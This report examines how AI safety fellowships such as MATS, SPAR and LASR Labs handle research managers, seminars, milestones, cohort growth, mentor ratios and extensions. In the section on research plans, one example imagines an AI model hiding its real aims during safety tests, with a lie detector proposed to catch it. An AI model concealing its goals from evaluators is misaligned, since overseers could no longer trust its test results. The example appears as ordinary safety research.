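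Even when a mentor is willing to help, their time may be better spent on other work. Among people who reported gaining productive hours, the mentors' valuations work out to $690 an hour. That figure is probably too high, since mentors got other benefits besides time, but it is 13 times the $53 an hour used above for a manager. Helping a fellow break a project into weekly goals doesn't usually require a mentor.

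The time saved could also let mentors take on more fellows. Mentors reported gaining 130 productive hours in total, enough for six more fellows at two hours a week each for ten weeks. The extra capacity wouldn't have helped much that winter, when MATS couldn't fund all the fellows its mentors wanted. Rocket and colleagues expected it to matter more in better-funded cohorts, when more mentors would reach their limit.

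A separate manager also makes it easier for fellows to get help. When every fellow meets the manager weekly, nobody has to decide whether a problem is serious enough to bother a busy mentor, or worry about how asking will affect their reputation. One fellow valued having a second perspective from someone other than their mentor.

### The job in 2026

At MATS, research managers now meet weekly with most fellows and mentors. The late-2026 advertisement lists four areas a manager might specialize in: theory, engineering, management and communication. A manager with an engineering background might help fellows program better, while one who specializes in communication might help them present their results. Some managers have coauthored papers they supported.

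Pay has risen quickly. MATS offered $48 to $82 an hour in spring 2025, compared with $44 to $62 the previous winter. The lowest salary in the 2026 advertisement works out to $62.50 an hour over a full year of 40-hour weeks, slightly more than the highest rate two years earlier. Senior managers, who also lead one to four other managers, can earn up to $200,000.

The former London manager, who worked mostly with fellows in extensions, spent about half an hour a week meeting each fellow and roughly another hour on follow-up, such as commenting on drafts or tidying notes for the mentor. At that rate, six fellows take nine hours a week and 15 take more than 22. This leaves time for the rest of the job, which can include running events, finding office space and helping to select mentors.

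At GovAI, research managers also grade applications, interview candidates and recruit supervisors, so they help decide who gets into the program. GovAI prefers managers with research experience but doesn't require it. In its job posting *Research Manager, AI Safety*, the Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative asks for experience in technical or policy research.

The table compares the research manager role at six programs. One row comes from Effective Altruism's *Research Manager, AI Governance*, an AI-written listing for a part-time job in London with an unnamed employer. A dash means the program doesn't give a figure.

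| Program | Fellows per manager | Advertised pay | Part in the research |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATS, 2026 | About 6 | $130,000–180,000 or £85,000–130,000 a year | Feedback on papers and plans |
| GovAI, 2026 | 10–15 | £83,000–105,000 a year | Feedback on plans and drafts; the supervisor has the main responsibility |
| Unnamed London program, 2026 | 8–14 | £58,500–70,000 a year if full-time | Feedback on drafts, methods and direction |
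| Pivotal | — | £42,000 a year for the winter 2025 round | Help with scoping the project |
| ERA | — | — | May mentor fellows directly |
| PIBBSS fellowship | — | $6,000–9,000 a month, plus accommodation | Supervises fellows day to day |

Pivotal hired managers for each of its main research areas in the winter 2025 round, and in its 2026 call it promises weekly support with scoping, obstacles and career planning. At the PIBBSS fellowship, run by Principles of Intelligence, the manager sets expectations for fellows and supports them alongside their mentors. According to ERA's *AI Research Managers*, a manager at ERA may also become a fellow's mentor.

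ERA admits fellows before finding them mentors, so it helps to have a research manager who can step in as mentor when a suitable one is hard to find. Combining the roles also spares the fellow from explaining the project to two people every week. But a manager who mentors will probably have to judge the fellow's work, which gives the fellow the same reason to hide problems as with any other mentor.

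## Seminars, required plans and final deliverables

In addition to individual help from research managers, programs hold talks, workshops and discussions for the whole cohort. Most also require fellows to submit or present work on set dates, which MATS calls milestones. Organizers use the group sessions to teach fellows about more of the field than one project covers, and the required work to check how projects are going. But both take time from research, and a MATS main phase has only 400 to 480 working hours.

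### From a standard course to seven discussions

Until 2023, MATS prepared incoming fellows with Alignment 201, an existing course on how to make AI systems do what people intend. Many fellows skipped its discussions. Rocket and colleagues say MATS dropped the course because of time constraints and feedback from fellows. They also thought it was wrong for MATS. Its designers had to serve remote students with very different backgrounds and career plans, little time and limited help from discussion leaders, while MATS fellows had passed a demanding selection process and would soon be living together in Berkeley.

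In winter 2023–24, MATS instead held weekly discussions for the first seven weeks of the main phase. The topics included how hard it is to align AI, what the leading AI companies are doing, and which government measures would reduce the risk. Each discussion lasted 60 to 90 minutes and had a reading list. MATS signed everyone up, but fellows could opt out.

The median fellow attended four of the seven discussions. In the final survey, 51% of fellows said they would have preferred fewer discussions, and another 5.7% wanted many fewer. One fellow found the discussions basic for anyone who already read forums such as LessWrong, and another wanted more technical readings. Many wanted stronger discussion leaders, but one fellow liked the random groups because they met people they wouldn't otherwise have talked to.

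One fellow estimated that each discussion took about half a day, including the reading. At that rate, all seven would take 3.5 of the main phase's 50 working days, or 7%, and the median fellow spent 4%. That seems a reasonable amount of time for an overview of the field. The timing was probably a bigger problem, because fellows also had to submit a research plan around week five. The same fellow said the discussions got much harder to fit in as deadlines approached, and would have put more of them at the start.

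MATS planned to hold more of the discussions early in the next program, give discussion leaders better guidance and let fellows opt in. Optional discussions save time for fellows who would get little from them. But the fellows who sign up to discuss AI strategy are probably those who already think about it, and a fellow who has never asked whether their project would reduce any risk may stay away. Kidd's later remark that few fellows engaged with MATS's strategy workshops suggests this is a real problem.

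The discussions probably didn't teach fellows much they wouldn't have learned anyway. Fellows' ratings of their own breadth rose by 1.93 points that winter, only slightly more than the 1.75-point rise over the eight weeks in Berkeley in summer 2023, which came after Alignment 201 had ended and didn't include the new discussions. In addition, the survey question was about the research agendas of major organizations, which only some of the seven discussions covered.

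### Talks by visiting researchers

MATS also cut its seminars by guest speakers, from 23 in summer 2023 to 12 the following winter, because attendance had been low. Fellows rated the 12 seminars 6.8 out of 10 on average. A 10 meant that the seminar had significantly changed the fellow's research interests or priorities, so 6.8 is better than it sounds. Fellows commented that the seminar had exceeded their expectations in a third of the ratings, and that it had fallen short in 23%. However, the surveys were optional, and people who expected a seminar to be useless presumably didn't attend.

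The median fellow considered seminars, workshops and strategy discussions each a small part of the program's value. But if each seminar lasts an hour, 12 of them take only 3% of a ten-week main phase, so even a small benefit could justify them. Seminars also use senior researchers' time efficiently, because a researcher can speak to 40 fellows in the same hour they could spend with one.

Surveys may miss some of the benefit of seminars. One alumnus told MATS that the biggest value of the program was a better picture of the field, which came from seminars, peers, other mentors and people at parties. The alumnus called this "an osmosis process" and found it hard to credit anyone in particular.

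Workshops are more practical. That winter, MATS held one on turning a research idea into a concrete project and another on testing language models, and several fellows particularly praised the one on burnout. Fellows also gave each other short, informal "lightning talks" every week, which let them practice presenting and hear about other projects.

Programs still offer workshops alongside seminars or question sessions. According to MATS's *Summer 2026*, fellows can attend workshops on parts of the research process and seminars on technical safety and governance. Pivotal Research's *AI Safety Research Fellow / Senior Research Fellow* lists workshops and question sessions with experts for the round that began in February 2026.

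### Five weeks of training before admission

Neel Nanda, who leads a team at Google DeepMind, puts most of the teaching in an online training phase before the main phase. In winter 2023–24, he admitted 10 of the 30 candidates in the training to the main phase, mainly based on their results in a paired research sprint at the end. Before the sprint, the candidates debated whether studying the inner workings of AI models was useful.

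Another 14 people took part as auditors, knowing they couldn't continue to the main phase. Rocket and colleagues see this as evidence that the training is worthwhile in itself. It is good evidence for the lectures and reading groups, because auditors had no chance of a place to motivate them. It isn't evidence for the sprint, because as far as MATS knows, no auditors did it, although they could have.

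*Neel Nanda MATS Applications Open Due Aug 29* describes a similar plan for autumn 2025. About 32 candidates would do three weeks of part-time preparation and a two-week full-time sprint, and about eight would continue. If part-time means 20 hours a week and full-time means 40, the training would take each candidate 140 hours. The 24 who didn't continue would spend 3,360 hours in total, as much time as seven fellows have in a 12-week main phase.

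Paying these candidates is also expensive. MATS promised $4,800 to each person who stopped after the training. At that rate, paying 24 candidates would cost $115,200, as much as the main-phase stipends of eight fellows at the time ($14,400 each).

Candidates who don't continue seem to benefit too. According to Nanda, the median participant considers the training 1.5 to 2.5 times as valuable as what they would otherwise have done. In the summer 2025 round, five people who weren't admitted to his stream found other MATS mentors through the training, and Nanda helped eight to ten write papers based on their sprints. Jay Bailey, who took part in an earlier round and wasn't selected, said the training helped them decide whether to stay in the field.

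The training for summer 2026 ended on 6 March, according to DMANET. MATS planned to send its other offers between mid-March and early April, so other mentors could see how people had done in the sprint before choosing fellows. According to MATS, one mentor, Arthur Conmy, planned to interview people from the sprint whom Nanda couldn't take.

Nanda acknowledges that some people find the competition very stressful, and that candidates have to organize most of their own learning because he is one person and there are more than 30 of them. Most events take place between 5 and 8 p.m. in the UK, which is the middle of the night in much of Asia. People with full-time jobs may struggle to find the time.

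The sprint is a much better way to choose fellows than an application form, because candidates do the work they would do in the program. It probably favors people who get results quickly over those who need a month to find a good question. Still, Nanda reports that all his recent fellows have published a paper at a top machine learning conference as joint first authors. Selection must account for some of that success, so it isn't clear how much the teaching contributes.

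This approach suits Nanda's stream because all his fellows need similar techniques and background reading. A stream in which one fellow studies export controls and another legal liability would have less to teach everyone in advance. Alignment 201 had a similar problem on a larger scale, because MATS gave the same course to fellows with a dozen research agendas.

### What goes into a research plan

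Every MATS fellow in winter 2023–24 had to submit a research plan halfway through the main phase. The plan consisted of a threat model (how AI could cause serious harm), a theory of change (how the research would make that harm less likely), and a specific project with its activities and expected outputs.

For example, a fellow might worry that an AI model could hide its real aims during safety tests. The theory of change might be that companies could catch such a model with a reliable lie detector. The project might be to build a detector for two open models and measure how many lies it misses, with first results due in week seven.

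Ten MATS alumni graded the plans and gave the fellows feedback. The medians for the three parts don't add up to the median total, as often happens with medians.

| Part of the plan | Points available | Median score |
|---|---|---|
| Threat model or risk factor | 20 | 15 |
| Theory of change | 40 | 32 |
| Planned activities and outputs | 40 | 32 |
| Whole plan | 100 | 76 |

Rocket and colleagues conclude from the median score of 76 that most fellows can form and present a research plan effectively. This conclusion is hard to judge without knowing what an experienced researcher's plan would score. The scoring also gives more points for the reasons behind a project than for the project itself. A fellow could score 60 with a perfect argument for why the problem matters and an experiment that has no chance of working.

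### Whether the plan is worth the time

Organizers hope a midterm plan will expose weak projects while there is still time to fix them. In a ten-week program, a fellow who learns in week five that their project is too ambitious can make it smaller but has little time to start a new one. MATS's research managers also ask fellows every week what is holding them up, so they should hear about most problems before the plan is due. Writing the plan may still help fellows, because they have to decide what result would count as success.

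Early warning matters more at SPAR, where fellows work from home for a few hours a week and staff can't see when a team has stopped meeting. According to SPAR's *Build AI Safety Skills Through Mentorship*, the midterm and final reports were mandatory so that each project would have "legible outputs" that other people could read. For spring 2026, SPAR promised mentors in *Work with promising talent to advance your research agenda* that regular written reports would keep fellows making steady progress.

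Reports take up the largest share of time for fellows who work the fewest hours. If a midterm and a final report take four hours each, they use 12% of the 65 hours that a SPAR fellow has at five hours a week, but only 3% of the 260 hours available at 20 hours a week. Teams can reduce the time each fellow spends on reports by sharing the writing.

The MATS plan also helps fellows apply for grants. MATS modeled it on the application form of the Long-Term Future Fund, which supports AI safety research, and many fellows reused parts of their plans in their applications. At the start of the program, 69% of fellows felt unconfident about submitting a grant proposal, and by the end 82% felt confident. The fund gave grants to 30 of the 42 who applied.

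Rocket and colleagues credit the updated plan and accompanying workshops with making grant writing less of an obstacle. But in summer 2023, when fellows wrote an earlier version of the plan, 70% were unconfident at the start and 80% were confident at the end. The update therefore seems to have made little difference to confidence. Neither round shows how confident fellows would have been without a plan.

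MATS also uses the milestones in deciding who gets an extension, which gives many fellows a reason to take them seriously. In summer 2023, however, some fellows neglected the plan because they already had funding or didn't want an extension, and some mentors told their fellows to put research first.

When MATS asked alumni whether the program had harmed their career outcomes, one answered that writing a research proposal and preparing a five-minute talk "took quite a bit of time away from research." This was one complaint among 72 alumni, in reply to a question that invited criticism, so it isn't evidence that the problem was widespread. But every fellow loses some research time to these tasks. If the proposal takes three days and the talk two, together they use 8% of a 12-week program and 10% of a 10-week one, such as the round MATS ran in autumn 2026.

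How much of that time fellows lose depends on what they do with the documents. Someone who turns the plan into a grant application would have had to write most of it anyway. A fellow who already has funding and a mentor who knows the project well gets much less out of the plan. One mentor in winter 2023–24 was glad that the research manager could help the fellow with the expected structure of the reports, so the mentor could concentrate on the content. Programs would save more time by accepting any document that covers the same points, such as a grant application or the draft introduction to a paper.

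### From talks to posters

At the end of the winter 2023–24 round, fellows gave ten-minute talks over two days. Audience members scored each talk out of 100, with up to 50 points for what the fellow had done, 30 for why it mattered and 20 for style. The average score was 86. The average talk received 15 evaluations, but one received only four. Many of the evaluators were other fellows, who may have been generous to people they had lived with for ten weeks. The scores are probably more useful as encouragement than as a measure of research quality.

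Ten-minute talks by 63 fellows take ten and a half hours, which fits into two days. By summer 2025 MATS had 98 fellows, and the same format would have taken more than 16 hours. Instead, MATS invited ten teams to give talks and had every fellow contribute to a poster session, a format it still uses. Posters let visitors talk at length with the fellows whose work interests them, but a fellow with an unfashionable topic may spend much of the session waiting for visitors.

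MATS chose the ten teams that would speak based on their mid-program research plans. This gave the speakers time to prepare, but it favored projects that sounded promising at that point over those that turned out well. A fellow who made a surprising discovery in week ten could show it only on a poster. MATS could have kept two or three of the ten places open until the last two weeks.

SPAR holds its Demo Day online. The December 2025 event featured more than 90 projects and a career fair with organizations such as METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities. Spending five minutes on each project would have taken at least seven and a half hours, so most visitors probably saw only a fraction of them. SPAR also gives prizes for the best posters and talks, which it says totaled $7,000 in the year before the spring 2026 round. For remote fellows who have never visited an AI safety office,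 Demo Day may be the best chance to meet an employer.

### A required paper or a free choice

LASR Labs requires every team to finish its research and submit it as an academic paper, whereas a poster or talk can present unfinished work. A preprint counts, so a team with a negative result can still meet the requirement.

MATS doesn't require a paper from every fellow, though some of its mentors aim for one. Nanda's fellows work in pairs on a paper and often use an extension to finish it. LASR teams have to submit their papers during the program. ERA requires a written output but lets fellows decide what kind.

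The survey of alumni from the first four MATS rounds gives some idea of what happens without a requirement. MATS found that 68% had published AI alignment research during or after the program. The most common publication was a LessWrong post, which 45% had written. By contrast, every LASR group in 2024 submitted a paper. The comparison is not entirely fair because LASR fellows work in teams, but a requirement evidently makes it harder to leave a project unwritten.

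A paper can also help a fellow get a job. One MATS alumnus said that the skills they had built and the workshop paper they had written "led directly to me getting a job in AI alignment." SPAR describes concrete work in general as a strong signal for future opportunities. A forum post can be such a signal too, but an employer has to read it to judge its quality, whereas a conference paper has already passed review.

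Some research is more useful in a form other than a paper. An official who has to comment on a draft law next month is more likely to read a three-page brief than an academic paper. A fellow who finds that a popular method doesn't work can warn others with a short post in a few days, while a paper might take another month. If a fellow's main result is software, good instructions may help other researchers more than a paper.

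The table shows what five programs or streams have offered and required recently. A dash marks a point with no confirmed entry.

| Program and round | Teaching | Due along the way | Due at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATS, summer 2026 | Workshops, seminars and lightning talks | In the past, a project proposal or research plan | Poster |
| Nanda's MATS stream, early 2026 | Five weeks online before the main phase | Sprint project before admission | Paper by each pair, often finished in an extension |
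| LASR Labs, winter 2027 | Project comparison in week 0, then workshops and talks | — | Submitted paper |
| SPAR, spring 2026 | — | Regular written reports | Poster or talk at Demo Day |
| Pivotal, early 2026 | Workshops and question sessions with experts | — | — |

For programs with many kinds of projects, the best rule is probably to require a written account of the results but let the fellow and mentor choose its form. They should choose early, since a fellow who can still pick any format in the last week will be tempted to pick the easiest. The midterm research plan would be a good place to record the choice, because it already has to list the fellow's expected outputs.

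## Cohort size and growth

MATS moved from talks to posters after growing by more than 50% in 18 months. It had 63 fellows in winter 2023–24, according to Rocket and colleagues, and 98 in summer 2025. The summer 2026 cohort had 120 fellows, the largest so far according to MATS. Since autumn 2026, MATS has run three cohorts a year instead of two.

SPAR offered more than 130 projects for spring 2026, about 50% more than in the previous round. A typical round has more than 400 fellows, chosen from over 2,000 applicants, according to Kairos' job advertisement *Head of SPAR*. AI Safety Camp's 2024 edition, its largest up to then, had 159 participants and only two staff.

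### How many fellows share a mentor

| Program and round | Fellows | Mentors | Fellows per mentor |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATS, summer 2023 | 60 | 15 | 4.0 |
| MATS, winter 2023–24 | 63 | 23 | 2.7 |
| MATS, winter 2024–25 | 77 | 38 | 2.0 |
| MATS, summer 2025 | 98 | 57 | 1.7 |
| MATS, summer 2026 | 120 | 100 | 1.2 |
| SPAR, 2026 | 400+ | 130+ | About 3 |
| AI Safety Camp, 2024 | 122 team members | 29 teams | 4.2 per team |

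Rocket and colleagues give the number of mentors in winter 2023–24 as both 20 and 23. The table uses 23 because they name that many mentors. With 20, the ratio would be 3.2. AI Safety Camp's total of 159 seems to include project leads, so the table counts only the people who joined a lead's team.

Between winter 2023–24 and summer 2026, the number of MATS fellows almost doubled while the number of mentors more than quadrupled, so the number of fellows per mentor fell by more than half. At the earlier ratio of 2.7 fellows per mentor, MATS would have needed only 44 mentors for its 120 fellows in summer 2026.

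Many fellows may share a mentor even at a ratio of 1.2 fellows per mentor. In the largest MATS stream, dozens of researchers from Anthropic, Redwood Research, OpenAI and elsewhere pitch projects. Each project has one primary mentor, and some also have co-mentors, who may attend meetings only when needed. If the 100 mentors include many co-mentors, the number of fellows per primary mentor is higher than 1.2.

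The average also hides differences between mentors. If one mentor has five fellows and three others have one each, the average is two, but five of the eight fellows share their mentor with four others. In *MATS mentor selection*, MATS reports that the median fellow in winter 2024–25 had a mentor with three fellows, though the average was about two. MATS still promises fellows at least an hour a week with their mentor, so the promised minimum hasn't risen as the ratio has fallen.

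### What another fellow costs a mentor

In Rocket and colleagues' survey of mentors in winter 2023–24, 95% said another fellow would slow their own projects, and 20% of all mentors said it would also take time from their other fellows.

The second figure is low partly because most mentors had fewer fellows than they had asked for, even after the stipend cut that paid for more places. MATS gave each place to the mentor for whom it expected an extra fellow to be most valuable. For example, it might give an experienced mentor a fourth fellow before giving a newer mentor a first, but give the newer mentor a first before giving the experienced mentor an eighth. If MATS had filled every request, more mentors would presumably have had to take time from their other fellows.

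These answers help explain why MATS would add mentors instead. The average fellow that winter reported three hours of mentor contact a week. At that rate, 120 fellows need 360 hours a week, which is 3.6 hours per mentor with 100 mentors, or 12 hours with 30. Many researchers can spare half a day a week for a fellowship, but far fewer can spare a day and a half.

### Whether the new mentors are as good

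Plenty of people have applied to be MATS mentors. For winter 2024–25, 87 people applied and asked for 223 fellows in total, when MATS expected to have 80 places. It accepted 38 of the applicants, or 44%. For the following summer, 115 people applied and MATS ended up with 57 mentors, or about 50%. MATS hasn't published how many people applied for summer 2026, but it would have needed at least 200 applicants to find 100 mentors without accepting more than half.

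For the winter 2024–25 program, 12 advisors rated MATS's mentor applicants from 1 to 10, and the median applicant had four reviewers. MATS generally accepted applicants who averaged 7 or higher, and chose some of those between 5 and 7 to make the research more varied. It set these cut-offs partly according to how many fellows it wanted, so a larger cohort tends to lower the cut-offs for mentors unless the number of strong applicants also grows.

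One commenter objected that outsiders had little basis for trusting the advisors' ratings, because MATS described the advisors only in aggregate, such as by how many worked on each subject. MATS replied that anonymity helped advisors be candid, as in peer review. It later named 10 of the 12 advisors; the other two declined. Outsiders can now judge whose opinions MATS relies on, but they can't tell from the names how good the mentors turned out to be.

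New mentors can also improve. Mentors in the winter 2023–24 MATS program estimated that it had made them 18% better at mentoring on average. One expected to take two or three interns the next summer and thought that, without MATS, they might have had the confidence to take only one or two. A program that accepts less experienced mentors may give some fellows worse advice now, but it increases the number of people who can supervise later.

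MATS already collects ratings of returning mentors from fellows and research managers, and uses them to decide how many fellows each mentor gets. If it published average ratings for new and returning mentors in each round, outsiders could see whether mentor quality fell as the number of mentors grew.

### What gets harder with size

Some staff work, such as commenting on proposals at AI Safety Camp, grows with the number of projects. In its funding appeal for the 2026 edition, the camp said two organizers could handle 25 projects and three could handle 35. It said it could host 40 with enough money for stipends, because paid participants would need less help from staff.

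According to the appeal, the camp would need $61,000, including money left over from earlier editions, to run 25 projects, or $2,440 each. The next ten would cost $30,000, or $3,000 each. Growth would not lower the cost per project because the camp's main expense is the time of its organizers, who spend more than half of it on communication and logistics.

Kairos says in the advertisement that SPAR "has outgrown the bandwidth currently available to it", and plans to hire research managers. At the MATS ratio of about six fellows per manager, 400 fellows would need about 67 managers. If SPAR's part-time fellows met a manager monthly rather than weekly, about 17 might be enough.

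A larger cohort also makes it harder to read applications carefully. MATS's *C7 — How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* gives 1,454 completed applications for summer 2025 and 2,210 for summer 2026, a 52% increase, while the number of places rose by 22%. Until 2025, each stream reviewed its own applicants. For summer 2026, MATS used a language model to screen out people who clearly fell short and to score the rest, and only about 600 applicants reached the mentors. This saves mentors a lot of reading, but an error in the scoring can now affect an applicant's chances with every mentor.

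Fellows in a large cohort also know a smaller share of it. Someone who gets to know five new people a week could meet everyone in a cohort of 60 within 12 weeks, but only half of a cohort of 120. Streams and shared housing give fellows a smaller group to belong to, but make it easier to talk only to people who study the same thing. This seems to have happened at AI Safety Camp, where participants became less willing to approach other teams.

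The number of outside researchers available to host fellows doesn't automatically grow with the program. In winter 2023–24, there were too many fellows for the number of hosts at both the FAR Labs lunch and the Constellation dinner, but fellows rated the dinner about a point higher than the previous round's. Rocket and colleagues mainly attribute the higher rating to moving the dinner from MATS's own office to Constellation's, where more of the hosts could join. With 120 fellows, MATS could send ten at a time, but a host who wanted to meet everyone would have to attend 12 lunches.

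### Bigger rounds or more of them

A program that wants 240 fellows a year could run two rounds of 120 or three rounds of 80. Running three rounds requires a third fewer bedrooms and desks and uses them for more of the year. It also makes fellows less likely to outnumber their hosts and lets rejected applicants try again after about four months instead of six.

More rounds also suit some mentors better. Before the change, MATS acknowledged that some might prefer to supervise outside its main summer and winter cohorts. But it thought fellows did best when they began projects alongside others, with seminars and workshops timed to fit, so it didn't want them to start whenever they liked. Running three cohorts a year gives mentors another starting date while fellows still start together.

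But staff then have to recruit, select and welcome a cohort three times a year, with less time between rounds to fix problems. The autumn round is also shorter. A mentor who takes part in every round has few months left for uninterrupted research, so a third round still requires more mentors unless the existing ones do more.

In its call for autumn applications, MATS didn't say that its other two rounds would shrink. If all three had 120 fellows, MATS would train 360 people a year. SPAR is also considering a third round, which would bring its total to more than 1,200 people a year if rounds stayed at their current size.

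### One large program or several small ones

A large program can spread fixed costs, such as visa sponsorship and an application system, over more people. Fellows with unusual interests, such as how AI agents bargain with one another, are also more likely to find a suitable mentor among 100 than among five.

The best argument for having several programs is that selection is unreliable. If each program overlooks a strong applicant 40% of the time, the chance that three programs judging independently all overlook the same person is about 6%. The real benefit is smaller, because programs look for many of the same things and popular applicants take up offers that others could have used. Applicants also have to complete three applications, and three teams have to read them.

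Programs seem to differ enough that keeping them separate has some benefits. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, a 2026 overview of hiring in the field, points out that even programs as similar as MATS and Astra may want different people. It suggests that programs tell rejected applicants about similar openings, or let applicants who came close at another program skip the first stage of selection. Either would reduce repeated work while keeping some of the benefits of separate programs.

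Small programs can also support research that a larger one would turn down. AI Safety Camp says it does this, and that keeping a program going costs less than rebuilding it after the organizers have left for other jobs. However, it needed at least $40,000 in donations to run a full 2026 edition. One commenter suggested that its wide range of projects made it harder to fund, since a donor who wants technical research may not want to pay for campaigns to slow AI down. The camp was reluctant to let donors choose which projects to fund, because of the paperwork and the risk of conflict between participants.

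Concentration matters more as MATS grows. A cohort of about 60 was already equal to 12% of the field's technical researchers in early 2024. 80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding* puts the number of people working full-time to reduce risks from advanced AI at over a thousand in 2025, so 360 MATS fellows a year would be a very large group by comparison. MATS can reduce the risk of a shared mistake by choosing varied mentors, but the same staff and advisors still decide what counts as varied. Separate programs with different funders would give better protection.

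### Whether standards have fallen

Mentors' ratings of MATS fellows have stayed about equally high as the program has grown. MATS's *C4 — Has selection quality improved across cohorts?* gives the average of four ratings: skill in the subject, research execution, knowledge of AI safety and commitment to its aims.

| Round | Ratings | Average out of 10 | Share at 8 or above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2024 | 95 | 7.20 | 22% |
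| Winter 2024–25 | 76 | 7.34 | 33% |
| Summer 2025 | 106 | 7.16 | 25% |
| Early 2026 | 93 | 7.52 | 40% |

These figures don't support the claim that fellows have got worse. They also don't fit Kidd's reply in November 2025 that mentor ratings had risen consistently. The latest average available then was the lowest of the three, though Kidd may have had earlier rounds in mind. The comparison is imperfect because the mentors changed too. If newer mentors are easier to impress, ratings could stay level even if fellows got worse.

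The selection data are another reason to think MATS could grow without losing much. MATS (2026) found that information from applications explained between 8% and 34% of the variation in mentors' later ratings, depending on the round. A coding test predicted admission but not mentors' ratings. If applications predict performance so weakly, the people just below the cut-off are probably about as good as those just above it. MATS had around 63 people on its waiting list for summer 2026, as many as in its whole winter 2023–24 cohort.

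But this evidence covers only people MATS admitted. Applications may be much better at separating them from the hundreds MATS rejected early, so the evidence supports adding dozens of places more strongly than adding hundreds. Finding suitable people can be difficult even at the current size. MATS filled only 77 of its 80 places in winter 2024–25, partly because some mentors took fewer fellows than MATS offered them. According to *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, many other fellowships also leave places empty, even though many accept fewer than 3% of applicants.

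### Whether the field has room for them

*How MATS addresses "mass movement building" concerns* (Kidd, May 2023) responds to critics of rapid growth. Some worried that there weren't enough jobs. Kidd replied that alumni had already started three teams or organizations that were hiring, and that more employers and funders would probably enter the field. Kidd added that alumni who returned to universities or companies could also do useful safety work there, or come back later with better skills.

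Critics also feared that training more people would speed up AI development. Kidd answered that most fellows already had graduate training in machine learning or a related subject and would have worked in AI anyway. Kidd also valued one additional safety researcher as highly as five to ten people working on AI capabilities, and thought a cohort was very unlikely to produce even one to five additional capabilities workers. The ratio is only a guess, but the argument doesn't depend on it much. If five of 60 fellows went into capabilities because of MATS, and only one in ten of the other 55 went into safety because of it, the program would have added about as many people to safety as to capabilities.

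The last concern was that newcomers would adopt their mentors' opinions. MATS told fellows to "download but don't defer", meaning they should learn how their mentors think without taking it on trust. It mixed fellows from different streams in housing and discussion groups, and several fellows changed mentors when their interests diverged. Growth may reduce this risk, since 100 mentors disagree about more things than 15 do.

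The answer about jobs has held up least well. In late 2025, John Teichman of MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders. Many organizations had more promising junior candidates than they could supervise, even when they had the money to hire them, because each senior researcher can guide only a few people well. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* projects that 2,000 to 2,500 people will finish technical research fellowships in 2026. Some will complete more than one program or return to their studies, but the total is still large for a field that had just over a thousand full-time workers a year earlier.

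The shortage of mentors that limits fellowships continues after the programs end. Programs can help by recruiting experienced people who will soon be able to supervise others, and *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* recommends that new programs do this. Adding places for beginners helps only if enough of them become mentors in time.

The possibility that advanced AI will arrive soon gives programs reasons both for and against growing quickly. In 2023, MATS said it was trying to get as many people as was prudent working in parallel, and that slower growth would be wiser if there were more time. But training a beginner who needs five years to become a good supervisor is less useful if the important decisions come in three. Teichman's interviewees expected AI to reduce demand for junior technical work within two to five years, which makes it more urgent to train people who can choose good questions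 and supervise others.

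## Extensions, bridge funding and the move into a job

Many fellows finish the main phase with an incomplete project and no job. An extension gives them several more months to complete the research and look for work.

Almost everyone in the spring 2024 extension of MATS joined to continue their research. According to MATS's retrospective on the extension, they felt they had only begun to build momentum after ten weeks, and they were far from publishable results. Many said the extension is often the only time fellows produce work that outsiders can assess. One of them, Sara Price, considered it the most valuable part of MATS because it left more time to explore independently and collaborate with people from other streams.

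### Four more months in 2024

The extension ran from 1 April to 25 July 2024. Of the 63 fellows from the winter main phase, 50 applied and MATS accepted 36, ten more than in the previous extension. They worked from London, Berkeley or home, partly because of visa rules.

Fellows had fewer events to attend and much more freedom, but also less mentoring. Some later advised their successors to plan for a mentor who is often absent. Research managers made up for some of the lost mentoring, and fellows found them more helpful than during the main phase. Several fellows felt isolated, and some suggested soft deadlines and regular group discussions. About a third of fellows felt their output had fallen short of their original goals, a third felt it had met them and a third felt it had exceeded them.

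About 75% published their research in some form, such as a paper, a blog post or a codebase. MATS gives two incompatible accounts of how many had peer-reviewed work, so the true number is unclear. In its summary, MATS reports that 57% of the fellows who published had work accepted at a conference, but it later reports that 57% of the whole cohort published a peer-reviewed paper. If these percentages cover all 36 fellows, the first means about 15 people and the second about 20.

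About five months after the extension, 18 of the 36 answered questions about their careers. Eleven (61%) were working full-time on AI safety, four (22%) were doing some safety-related work, and three (17%) were unemployed. Six of the 18 were doing independent research, four were pursuing PhDs, and one had co-founded a safety organization, Decode Research. The retrospective also gives inconsistent figures for how many worked at existing organizations, with 6% at technical safety organizations in one place and about 17% at "established orgs" in another. The higher figure, three people, would make the categories add up to 18.

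With so few answers, the unemployment rate is very uncertain. If everyone who didn't respond had found something, it would be 8%. It could also be well above 17%, since people who are struggling to find work may not want to fill out a survey about it.

Fellows had the least success with the leading AI companies. Most had hoped to join one, but MATS found no clear case of anyone who planned to and did. One person joined such a company in a technical job outside safety. Yet about ten months earlier, mentors thought that 23 of 56 fellows could get an offer from an AI company's safety team within a year if they wanted one. Perhaps the mentors were too optimistic, or the companies had too few openings. The comparison also leaves out fellows who didn't need an extension because they found a job straight after the main phase.

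### From finding a grant to automatic funding

Early extensions depended on outside money. Open Philanthropy's *Conjecture — SERI MATS (2023)* describes a $245,000 grant for a London extension of the third MATS cohort. According to MATS's May 2024 FAQ, fellows who wanted an extension had to write a grant application halfway through the main phase to cover their housing, living expenses and office space.

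In practice, these grants largely determined who could continue. The Long-Term Future Fund supported 30 fellows from the winter cohort, and five others already had funding. The total of 35 is almost exactly the number who took part in the extension.

Rocket and colleagues valued this system because funders gave an outside opinion of each fellow's research. But MATS told fellows that funders would probably also ask for the mentor's endorsement and usually defer to it, so the opinion wasn't very independent. The system also took time from research and left fellows unsure of their income. Funding became a bigger obstacle for fellows during the winter main phase, whereas it had become a smaller one the previous summer. Rocket and colleagues suggest this was partly because fewer mentors hired their fellows right after the program.

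In September 2024, MATS still offered four-month extensions that required external funding. By March 2025, it was advertising extensions of 6 to 12 months (MATS, 2025). MATS now arranges the funding itself, which protects fellows from changes among funders. EA Funds, for example, has announced that it is closing the Long-Term Future Fund and starting a Transformative AI Fund with a full-time team.

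| | Spring 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 4 months | 6 or 12 months |
| Funding | Grants that fellows had to find | Arranged by MATS |
| Applicants accepted | 72% | About 80% |
| Fellows who continue | 36 of 63 | About 75% |
| Extension's share of all fellow-time | About 48% | About 60% |

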